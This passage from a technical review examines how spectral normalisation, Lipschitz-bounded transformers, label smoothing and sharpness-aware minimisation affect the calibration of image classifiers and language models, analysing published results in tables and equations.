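| CIFAR-10, clean | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
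| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.099 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.258 | 0.268 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| ImageNet, clean | 0.032 | 0.079 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 0.103 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.045 |
| Bacterial DNA, known classes | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.041 | 0.019 |

CLINC is the only language task. It contains requests to a chatbot that offers 150 services, along with out-of-scope requests that none of the services can handle. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the in-scope requests only. They measured accuracy on in-scope test requests, but ECE on in-scope and out-of-scope requests together.

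Spectral normalisation alone made BERT's calibration worse and lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 95.4%. The Gaussian process alone tripled the ECE. Combining the two, as SNGP does, gave the lowest ECE of the four versions, with an accuracy of 96.6%. This fits the theory behind SNGP that an output layer that responds to distance between inputs is useful only if the earlier layers preserve that distance. SNGP's ECE was close to the 0.013 of an ensemble of ten BERT models, which took almost five times as long to run.

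### Why the BERT result is hard to interpret

The experiment constrained a single weight matrix, in the layer that prepares BERT's summary of the sentence for the classifier. It left the transformer layers unconstrained, so it did not bound the Lipschitz constant of BERT as a whole. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced SNGP, justifies this design on the grounds that pretrained BERT already preserved distances well and that constraining its hidden layers might harm both accuracy and calibration. It gives no figures for a fully constrained BERT. If this reasoning is right, it is evidence against applying spectral normalisation throughout a pretrained language model.

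The ECE on CLINC also depends on how out-of-scope requests are counted, since none of the services is a correct answer to them. The description of the evaluation doesn't specify this. If they count as errors, the low ECEs are surprising. Suppose a fifth of the test requests were out of scope. The plain model would then be right on about 77% of all requests, and an ECE of 0.024 would require its mean confidence to be below 80%. If its mean confidence were 95% on in-scope requests, it could be at most about 18% on the others, which is very low for a model that never saw such requests in training. Whatever the rule was, SNGP's lower ECE may partly reflect better recognition of out-of-scope requests rather than better calibration on in-scope ones. Its AUROC for telling the two kinds apart was 0.969, compared with 0.897 for the plain model.

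Differences in training may matter too. Liu and colleagues list 40 passes through the data for SNGP and 150 for "the original BERT model", with different learning rates. If the second figure refers to the plain model in the table, that model had almost four times as many passes to become overconfident in. The log losses would be consistent with such a difference, at 3.56 for the plain model, 3.57 and 3.59 for the two single-component versions, and 1.22 for SNGP.

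### On images, the output layer does most of the work

Spectral normalisation had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues also added it to networks that used dropout at test time, to ensembles of ten networks, and to networks trained on artificially altered images. They tested each kind of network on both CIFAR datasets, with and without the Gaussian process, on clean and corrupted images. Across all 32 comparisons, including those for the single networks in the table, spectral normalisation never changed the ECE by more than 0.01.

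One reason may be that the constraint was loose. For these image networks, Liu and colleagues limited the largest singular value of each weight matrix to 6, because tighter limits on convolutional layers hurt accuracy. Any matrix already below that limit would not have changed. The two-sided guarantee doesn't apply here either, since it needs a limit below 1.

The same limit had a large effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Spectral normalisation alone raised the ECE from 0.032 to 0.079 on clean images but lowered it from 0.103 to 0.074 on corrupted ones. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, so the changes in ECE must have come from changes in confidence. The constraint probably lowered the network's confidence everywhere, making it underconfident on clean images and less overconfident on corrupted ones. When the network already had a Gaussian process,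 adding spectral normalisation lowered the ECE by only 0.004 on both clean and corrupted images.

The DNA experiment is the main exception. In it, a small convolutional network trained from scratch classified short sequences into ten classes of bacteria. Spectral normalisation alone halved the ECE, reducing it more than the Gaussian process alone did. It also raised accuracy from 84.4% to 85.6%. If the network was overconfident, the higher accuracy accounts for about half of the 2.4-point fall in ECE, and the rest is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the constraint itself can improve calibration.

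A stricter way of enforcing the two-sided condition, which penalises the network whenever its slope differs from a target, did worse. Liu and colleagues combined this penalty with their Gaussian-process layer on CIFAR-100, and the ECE was 0.112, compared with 0.034 for the Gaussian process alone. Accuracy was only 0.6 points lower, far too little to explain the difference in ECE. They suggest that the penalty restricts the network too much on harder tasks. In a block that adds its result to its input, a target slope of 1 can push the added part towards zero, so the block just copies its input.

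### The need for both components faded

In 2020, the image results had looked much more like those on CLINC. These are the ECEs that Liu and colleagues reported then for corrupted images, next to the later figures:

| Version | CIFAR-10, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2022 | CIFAR-100, 2020 | CIFAR-100, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.272 | 0.268 |
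| Gaussian process only | 0.175 | 0.100 | 0.166 | 0.059 |
| Both | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.060 |

In the 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation and the Gaussian process output layer each raised the ECE when used alone, and only the combination lowered it. In the 2022 experiments, the Gaussian process alone did as well as the combination on both datasets. By then the researchers were tuning the size of the variance on held-out data, and for CIFAR they computed the variance exactly instead of with a running average. Either change could have improved the output layer enough that adding spectral normalisation no longer helped. Other details must have changed too, because the plain network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 72.9% to 79.0%.

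The CLINC figures, however, are identical in the two papers, so they probably come from the original experiments. A better-tuned Gaussian process might have removed the apparent benefit of spectral normalisation there as well. The CLINC result is the only one in which the constraint seems essential for a language model, and it predates the changes that made the constraint unnecessary for images.

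### Why ordinary attention has no global bound

Constraining BERT's hidden layers would not have been enough to bound the whole network, because spectral normalisation limits only the weights. The steepness of self-attention also depends on the size of its inputs, as a stripped-down version with one number per token and no weights shows. The output for the first token is an average of all the tokens, weighted by a softmax over their products with the first:

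$$f_1=\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(x_1x_j)\,x_j$$

Let the tokens be 0, $t$ and $-t$. All the products with the first token are zero, so the three tokens get equal weight and the output is 0. If the first token now increases slightly, weight moves from $-t$ to $t$. The slope of the output at this point is

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1}=\frac{1+2t^2}{3}$$

This is 1 when $t=1$, 67 when $t=10$ and 6,667 when $t=100$. Since $t$ can be arbitrarily large, the slope has no upper bound, so there is no finite Lipschitz constant.

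Real transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector and so keeps $t$ from growing without limit. But this step can also be very steep, because it divides a vector by its standard deviation, with a small constant added to the variance to avoid division by zero. If that constant is 0.00001 and the entries of the vector are almost equal, layer normalisation magnifies small differences between them by a factor of up to 316.

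In 2023, Ye, Ma and colleagues, in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, proposed a form of attention that does have a bound. They replaced the product of two tokens with a negative squared distance, scaled by the size of the inputs:

$$S_{ij}=-\alpha\,\frac{\lVert x_iW_Q-x_jW_K\rVert^2}{\lVert Q\rVert_F\,\lVert X^{\top}\rVert_{(\infty,2)}}$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the usual attention weight matrices, and the two norms in the denominator measure the size of the token vectors after and before multiplication by $W_Q$. Doubling all the token vectors quadruples both the numerator and the denominator, so the scores stay the same, whereas with ordinary products they would quadruple. A small constant $\alpha$ tightens the bound but discards information about which tokens are relevant, and a large one makes the bound very loose.

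Ye and colleagues report better calibration than earlier single-network methods, including SNGP, but all their benchmarks were image classification. Their baseline figures for an ordinary network and for dropout match those that Liu and colleagues published in 2020 for a convolutional network, while the new model is a transformer with about half as many parameters and a different training procedure. A lower ECE could come from any of these differences. For language models, the work is useful mainly because it shows that attention can have a Lipschitz bound without spectral normalisation. According to earlier research that Ye and colleagues cite, applying spectral normalisation to attention makes training extremely slow.

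### Language models with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) went further and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the entire language model throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, scaled the attention scores down more than usual, and limited the singular values of every weight matrix after each training step. Some runs used spectral normalisation, while others used a new method that reduces the singular values above the limit and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

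They also changed how each block combines its result with its input. Ordinary blocks add the two, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every layer even if the added part has a constant of only 1. Newhouse and colleagues took a weighted average instead. For a network with $N$ layers, the constant after a block is at most

$$L_{\text{new}}=\Bigl(1-\frac1N\Bigr)L+\frac1N\,L\,L_{\text{block}}$$

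The bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its blocks' constants. If every block has a constant of 1, the bound stays at 1 however deep the network is, but with twelve blocks that each have a constant of about 84, it is about $10^{23}$.

A small model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, did well with a bound below 2. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a standard baseline that may have been poorly tuned. The results were much worse at 145 million parameters on text from the internet. Accuracy here is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly:

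| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest limits on the weights | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 |
| Looser limits | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 |
| Loosest limits | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 |
| Standard training | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 |

The model with a bound of 10 was far less accurate than the baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound grow to $10^{264}$ and train on four times as much text. They couldn't compare the constrained models with an otherwise identical unconstrained one, because training diverged when they removed the limits on the weights.

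A bound of $10^{264}$ is mathematically valid but places no practical limit on confidence. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number much smaller than $10^{-45}$. If two inputs differed by that much, the bound would still let the model's outputs differ by $10^{219}$, while a logit gap of 10 between two options is enough for more than 99.99% confidence. A model could therefore satisfy this bound and still switch from near-total confidence in one answer to near-total confidence in another after the smallest change a computer can make to the embeddings.

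The model's true Lipschitz constant could be many orders of magnitude lower than the $10^{264}$ bound, because the calculation assumes that every layer amplifies the same change as much as it can, which real inputs are unlikely to cause. On one large batch of text, the largest activation in this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. However, small activations don't show how fast confidence changes with the input or whether it matches accuracy.

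A bound of 10 constrains the network and may instead make a language model underconfident about tokens that are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so high confidence needs a large gap between logits. A gap of 2.2 gives 90% confidence when there are two options, but with 50,000 tokens, the leading token's logit must be about 13 higher than all the others. A tight limit on how far logits can move could prevent such a gap. The high log loss of the model with a bound of 10 is consistent with underconfidence, but low accuracy would also raise the loss.

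Newhouse and colleagues evaluated their language models mainly on loss and accuracy, so the effect on calibration remains open. Their closest evidence on confidence comes from two small image classifiers, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that were both right on about 45% of CIFAR-10 images. On unaltered images, the classifier with the lower bound gave the correct class a lower average probability, which suggests that it was less confident at the same accuracy. Its probability for the correct class also fell more slowly when the researchers altered the images to fool the classifiers. Lower confidence would have improved calibration if the other classifier was overconfident, and worsened it otherwise.

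## Does label smoothing keep instruction-tuned models calibrated?

Label smoothing has the best evidence of any smoothness method for instruction tuning. In the published experiments, it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) for every model and tuning dataset, sometimes by a factor of more than ten, while accuracy barely changed. However, the experiments didn't measure discrimination, which label smoothing has damaged in image classifiers. They also didn't test models after the preference and reinforcement training that most chatbots go through.

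### What the smoothed targets ask for

With $K$ options and a smoothing rate of $\beta$, the target is $1-\beta+\beta/K$ for the correct option and $\beta/K$ for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these targets, which requires a logit gap of

$$\ln\frac{1-\beta+\beta/K}{\beta/K}=\ln\left(1+\frac{K(1-\beta)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the earlier example, with four options and a rate of 0.1, the gap is $\ln 37$, or 3.6.

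In instruction tuning, the options are all the tokens in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3. The target probability is then just over 0.9 for the correct token and 0.0000008 for each of the others, which corresponds to a logit gap of about 14.

A logit gap of 14 hardly limits a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question. Suppose the correct answer is A and the model matches its smoothed targets exactly. A then has a probability of 0.9, while B, C and D have 0.0000008 each. Confidence is usually calculated from these four probabilities alone, which gives 99.9997% for A. Nearly all of the 10% that smoothing moved away from A went to tokens outside this calculation.

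Smoothing over the vocabulary also leaves justified uncertainty almost unchanged. If A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, the best smoothed probabilities are 63% and 27%, which rescale to 70% and 30%. Smoothing over only the four answer letters would give A 65.5%, which is slightly underconfident.

Any effect on the answer letters must therefore be indirect. The smoothed loss can be rewritten as the ordinary log loss plus a penalty:

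$$L_{\text{smooth}}=L_{\text{log}}+\beta\,(z_y-\bar z)$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct token's logit and $\bar z$ is the average logit over the vocabulary. The penalty applies to every token of every training response, so it probably makes the network produce smaller logits in general, with smaller gaps between those for the answer letters. Huang and colleagues show that label smoothing is also equivalent to starting with a prior belief in an even distribution. With a prior strength of 0.1, each training token counts as one real observation plus a tenth of an imaginary one, split equally across the vocabulary.

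Label smoothing does not limit how fast a model's output changes with its input. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, prove such a limit for models whose logits have a Lipschitz constant of $L$. If the embeddings of two contexts are a distance $d$ apart, the KL divergence between their next-word distributions is at most $2Ld$. Suppose a model gives 92.5% to A in one context and 92.5% to B in another context 0.1 away, with 2.5% for each remaining option. The divergence is 3.25, so this is impossible if $L$ is below 16. Label smoothing allows it at any distance, because its loss has no term comparing two inputs.

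### Results on three models

In their 2025 experiments, Huang and colleagues trained base versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on three instruction datasets, with and without label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. The table gives the results on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt:

| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, unsmoothed | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, unsmoothed | ECE, smoothed |
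|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9% | 59.0% | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 63.6% | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 53.2% | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.3% | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1% | 64.6% | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3% | 53.1% | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.2% | 0.071 | 0.014 |
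| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4% | 64.6% | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Better accuracy might explain JacHess's improvements, but it can't explain these. Accuracy never rose by more than 1.1 percentage points and fell in four of the nine comparisons, so the models must have become less confident. If Gemma was overconfident at every confidence level after ordinary tuning on Tulu 3, its mean confidence was about 87%. With smoothing, its mean confidence must have been within 2 points of its accuracy, which was 53.1%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so an ECE between 0.01 and 0.02 is close to what a perfectly calibrated model would get from sampling error alone.

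Huang and colleagues also tested the models on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. After tuning on Alpaca, the HellaSwag results for Mistral and Gemma are identical in every figure, with and without smoothing. This is almost certainly a copying error, so neither pair is usable. Smoothing reduced ECE in all 25 remaining comparisons, including the nine on MMLU. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, it typically reduced ECE by about half.

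The root-mean-square calibration errors in the same results also fell, but they are hard to interpret. Many are lower than the ECE (for example, 0.177 against 0.341 for Gemma after Tulu 3), which is impossible if both measures use the same answers and bins.

Label smoothing once required extra memory. Efficient implementations of ordinary log loss avoid storing a logit for every token in the vocabulary, but the smoothed loss needs the sum of all the logits. Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program that computes this sum in small blocks. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000, it reduced the memory needed to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients from 28,000 to 1,164 megabytes. The program needs the same amount of memory without smoothing.

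### Results in other languages

In the multilingual experiments described earlier, Huang and colleagues also tuned each model with label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. These are the average ECEs, next to the unsmoothed figures:

| Model | Tuning data | GlobalMMLU, unsmoothed | GlobalMMLU, smoothed | MMLU-ProX, unsmoothed | MMLU-ProX, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
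| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

On GlobalMMLU, smoothing brought every model close to the ECE of its base version, which was between 0.023 and 0.051. It also reduced overconfidence in Yoruba, even though the tuning data contained no Yoruba. This fits the idea that smoothing restrains the model's logits in general, rather than teaching it which questions are hard.

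The entropy of the models' answers also supports this explanation. With four options, entropy is 2 bits when the probabilities are equal and 0 when the model is certain. Gemma's average entropy on GlobalMMLU was 1.79 bits before tuning, 0.95 after ordinary tuning on OpenHermes, and 1.67 after smoothed tuning. So although smoothed tuning spread probability over the whole vocabulary, it also spread probability over the answer options.

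The gains on MMLU-ProX were smaller, especially for Llama, and those figures need some caution. After ordinary tuning on OpenHermes, Llama's average entropy was only 0.435. A distribution with an entropy of $H$ bits has a highest probability of at least $2^{-H}$, so Llama's mean confidence must have been at least 74%. Its accuracy was 25.9%, so the ECE of its top answers should be at least 0.48, but the reported ECE is 0.159. Scoring all the options instead of only the top one would lower the ECE and may explain the discrepancy. Smoothing also raised this model's accuracy to 35.0%, so the small improvement in ECE doesn't isolate smoothing's effect on confidence.

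### Does the entropy bound explain the weaker results?

When Huang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, label smoothing improved calibration less in the smaller models. They attribute this to a limit on how concentrated a small model's predictions can be when its vocabulary is large.

A language model's last layer multiplies a representation of $D$ numbers by a matrix to produce the logits. Let $\rho$ be the matrix's largest singular value times the largest possible size of an entry in the representation. The vector of logits then has a length of at most $\rho\sqrt D$. For a given length, the most concentrated distribution has one high logit and equal logits for all the other tokens. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the gap between them is

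$$G=\rho\sqrt{\frac{DV}{V-1}}\approx\rho\sqrt D$$

This gives the minimum entropy, here in natural units:

$$H\ge\ln\bigl(1+(V-1)e^{-G}\bigr)+\frac{G\,(V-1)\,e^{-G}}{1+(V-1)\,e^{-G}}$$

The model can give any token a probability of at most $1/(1+(V-1)e^{-G})$. If $\rho$ is 0.3 and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, then with $D=2{,}048$ the gap is at most 13.6, so the highest possible probability is 86% and the entropy is at least 2.05. Increasing $D$ to 4,096 lets the gap reach 19.2, which raises the highest possible probability to 99.94% and lowers the minimum entropy to 0.01.

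Huang and colleagues conclude that small models with large vocabularies can't become very overconfident, so label smoothing has little overconfidence to correct. One of their comparisons fits this conclusion. Smoothing changed calibration less in the original Gemma 2B than in Llama 3.2 1B, which has the same representation size but a smaller vocabulary.

But the bound is probably not the explanation. Its strength depends on $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1 instead of 0.3, even the smaller model can have a gap of 45, which allows near-certainty. The bound also applies to the whole vocabulary, while ECE on MMLU uses only the probabilities of the four answer letters. With a maximum gap of 10, no token could have a probability above 15%, but once the four letters' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the model could still have 99.99% confidence in one of them.

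Gemma 2 2B fits the theory even less well. It was by far the most overconfident model on MMLU and gained the most from smoothing. Under the theory, its vocabulary of 256,000 and representation size of only 2,304 should make it one of the models least able to become overconfident.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to logit capping, which Gemma 2 uses to keep its logits within a fixed range. They argue that capping lowers the minimum entropy and so allows a small model to be overconfident. However, capping should have the opposite effect, because it replaces a logit $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$, which is never further from zero than $z$. With a cap of 30, for example, logits of 40 and 15 become 26.1 and 13.9, and the gap shrinks from 25 to 12.2. Shorter logit vectors raise the minimum entropy, as Huang and colleagues note when they discuss dividing logits by a temperature above 1.

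A simpler explanation is that smoothing helps most where ordinary tuning has caused the most overconfidence. The small Llama models may have had little overconfidence to correct, for reasons unrelated to their vocabulary.

### Better calibration but worse discrimination?

The main objection to label smoothing is that it can make confidence less useful for finding errors. This matters for selective classification, in which a system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains or asks a person. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent et al., 2024) compares image classifiers that differ only in their smoothing rate. Smoothing often improved overall accuracy, but the smoothed models made more errors among their most confident answers. To keep the error rate at or below 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed models had to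 abstain on almost every image.

They also mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects and examined the 10% of answers in which each model was most confident. For one standard network, 1.8% of these 9,088 answers were wrong without label smoothing, 5.2% with a smoothing rate of 0.1, and 10.0% with a rate of 0.3.

The explanation comes from how smoothing changes the training gradient. Compared with ordinary log loss, it pushes down the model's highest logit with a strength of

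$$\alpha\,(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

where $\alpha$ is the smoothing rate and $P_{\text{error}}$ is the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to two answers, one with a 95% chance of being right and the other with a 50% chance. With four options and a rate of 0.1, the push is 0.07 on the more reliable answer and 0.025 on the less reliable one. The more reliable answer loses more confidence, so it may end up ranked below the other.

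This problem arises only where the model fits the data poorly. If it matched the smoothed probabilities exactly, the ranking would stay the same, because smoothing preserves the order of the true probabilities. Xia and colleagues checked their explanation on test images. Among answers with the same confidence, the smoothed model's wrong answers tended to have higher top logits than its right ones. The ordinary model showed little difference.

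*MaxSup* (2025) identifies a related flaw. When the model's top answer is wrong, raising that answer's logit also raises the average logit, which lowers the smoothing penalty. Smoothing therefore rewards confidence in the wrong answer, although the ordinary log loss discourages it much more strongly. For example, if the wrong answer has a logit of 4, the correct one 2 and two others 0, log loss pushes the wrong logit down with a strength of 0.85, and smoothing at a rate of 0.1 weakens this by only 0.025. The proposed fix penalises the highest logit instead of the correct one, so it restrains right and wrong answers alike.

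Xia and colleagues found another remedy that needs no retraining. They subtract the average logit from all the logits, divide the results by their overall size and use the largest one to rank the answers. This recovered most of the lost performance in smoothed models and made little difference to ordinary ones. A system could use this score to decide when to abstain and still report the softmax probability as its confidence, since the score isn't a probability. The method requires access to the logits.

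It is unclear how far the objection applies to instruction-tuned language models. The gradient argument doesn't depend on the type of network, and although the $\alpha/K$ term almost disappears with a large vocabulary, the imbalance remains. However, Xia and colleagues' only language experiment used small recurrent networks trained on film reviews. Smoothing lowered the overall error rate and worsened selective classification there too, but the smoothing rate was 0.6, compared with 0.1 in the instruction-tuning experiments.

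Huang and colleagues report accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether the better calibration came with worse discrimination. Measuring AUROC before and after smoothing would show this.

### Does the benefit survive later training?

Label smoothing changes the loss during supervised tuning but doesn't constrain the network afterward. Later training with a different objective can therefore raise the model's confidence again, and right-or-wrong rewards encourage this increase.

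The closest test measured coding performance, not calibration. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on written solutions and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. Models trained for more passes over the written solutions had lower entropy and did worse after GRPO. They tried to restore the entropy of the most heavily trained model with label smoothing at a rate of 0.1. Before GRPO, its single-attempt success rate rose from 18.7% to 60.0%. But during GRPO, its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts peaked at only 21.4%, compared with 52.7% without smoothing.

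They suggest that smoothing failed because it adds probability to every token, including tokens that couldn't lead to a correct program. A model that matched the targets exactly would choose a random token about 10% of the time, so it would almost never write 400 tokens without an error. But such a model also couldn't have had a 60% success rate before GRPO.

The results are also odd because a model's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts can't be lower than its chance on a single attempt. Either performance collapsed by the first evaluation, within the first 50 steps of GRPO, or the figures from before and during GRPO aren't comparable. The smoothing experiment also used only one training run. It suggests that label smoothing might interfere with reinforcement learning, but the evidence is weak.

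Other experiments show that the choice of final training stage matters for calibration, although they didn't use label smoothing. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, started with an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B that had already been through reinforcement learning. They gave it further training in three ways on the same data, which covered the seven tasks they used for testing:

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
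|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |

Supervised training without softened labels improved both calibration and discrimination. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Supervised training reduced ECE to about 0.07 on commonsense questions and 0.04 on content moderation, while models trained with GRPO still gave most answers a confidence near 100%. In both cases the starting model was already overconfident, so GRPO failed to repair poor calibration, but we can't conclude that it would damage good calibration. The results suggest that developers who want calibrated probabilities might do better to finish with a supervised stage.

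Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probabilities of uncertain outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. GRPO made the predictions overconfident, but two other reinforcement learning methods, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated ones. GRPO caused overconfidence because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation within each group of attempts, and removing that step fixed the problem.

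Starting from a better-calibrated model can also help when the later rewards take confidence into account. Wang and colleagues first used supervised training to teach a model to state suitable confidence values, then applied reinforcement learning methods that reward calibration. With one of these methods, the supervised stage reduced the final ECE on a set of mathematics problems from 0.291 to 0.088 and raised AUROC from 0.636 to 0.760. Label smoothing might not give the same advantage, because it only restrains token probabilities and doesn't train the model to state its confidence.

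## Do flat minima and weight noise improve calibration?

Training image classifiers to reach flat minima has greatly improved their calibration, but comparable results for language models are hard to find. The evidence on language models instead concerns weight noise, a related idea that treats the fine-tuned weights as uncertain. In some experiments, weight noise more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE). Much of that improvement comes from averaging the predictions of many slightly different models rather than from finding better weights.

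### How SAM finds a flat minimum

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise the worst loss $L$ within a distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}L(\theta+\varepsilon)$$

Finding the exact worst point would take too long, so each training step approximates it. SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

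$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert},\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. The earlier model has a single weight $W$ and a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-W})$. At $W=2$ the loss is 0.127 and its slope is −0.119. With a radius of 0.5, SAM moves to $W=1.5$, where the loss is 0.201 and the slope is −0.182. It then returns to $W=2$ and updates the weight using the steeper slope.

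### Does SAM make predictions less certain?

Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that SAM implicitly raises the entropy of a model's predictions. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct label at the original weights and $\tilde p$ its probability after the uphill move. Since that move raises the loss, $\tilde p$ is lower than $p$. They prove that

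$$-\ln\tilde p\;\ge\;-\ln p-\lambda H(p)+H(\tilde p),\qquad \lambda=\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}>1$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. SAM minimises the left-hand side. On the right, a higher $H(p)$ lowers the total, and $\lambda$ gives it more weight than $H(\tilde p)$. Tan and colleagues conclude that SAM pushes $p$ away from certainty.

The inequality doesn't establish this. If $p$ is 0.9 and $\tilde p$ is 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.223 and the right-hand side is −0.044, so the bound is uninformative because a log loss can't be negative. In general, the bound is weaker than the obvious fact that the uphill move doesn't lower the loss. Also, minimising a quantity doesn't necessarily minimise a lower bound on it.

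The one-weight model is a counterexample to the general idea that flat minima improve calibration. In it, SAM follows a slope about 1.5 times as steep as ordinary training does, so confidence rises faster with SAM. The loss curve also flattens as the model becomes more confident, with its curvature falling from 0.105 at $W=2$ to 0.00005 at $W=10$.

In real networks, which have many weights and conflicting examples, the experiments do support Tan and colleagues. When they increased $\rho$ from 0.02 to 0.2 in two image classifiers, the entropy rose steadily. On CIFAR-10, ECE first fell and then rose, as it does when other smoothness methods are applied too strongly.

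They also propose a variant called CSAM, which reduces the influence of examples the model gets right with high confidence. If an example's $\tilde p$ is above 1/2, CSAM multiplies its loss by $(1+\tilde p)^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma=1$ and $\tilde p=0.9$, the example contributes 53% of its usual loss.

### Calibration results on images

All of Tan and colleagues' calibration tests use image classifiers. These are their results on ImageNet for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and two vision transformers:

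| Network | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 77.0% | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | SAM | 77.3% | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| ResNet-50 | CSAM | 78.0% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| ViT-S/32 | Standard | 65.0% | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| ViT-S/32 | SAM | 69.2% | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| ViT-S/32 | CSAM | 70.0% | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| ViT-S/16 | Standard | 71.4% | 0.097 | 0.037 |
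| ViT-S/16 | SAM | 75.4% | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| ViT-S/16 | CSAM | 75.9% | 0.016 | 0.013 |

SAM lowered ECE by more than half in every network. For the transformers, higher accuracy could explain half to two thirds of the drop if the standard models were overconfident throughout. For ResNet-50, accuracy rose by only 0.35 percentage points while ECE fell by 1.9, so most of the drop must have come from a change in confidence.

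It is less clear whether flatness is the reason. Tan and colleagues trained a smaller network on CIFAR-100 in five ways and measured the largest curvature of the loss at the final weights, where lower curvature means a flatter minimum. Focal loss, like CSAM, gives less weight to examples the model is already confident about.

| Training | ECE | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.130 | 632 |
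| Focal loss | 0.019 | 497 |
| Label smoothing | 0.023 | 584 |
| SAM | 0.013 | 178 |
| CSAM | 0.011 | 148 |

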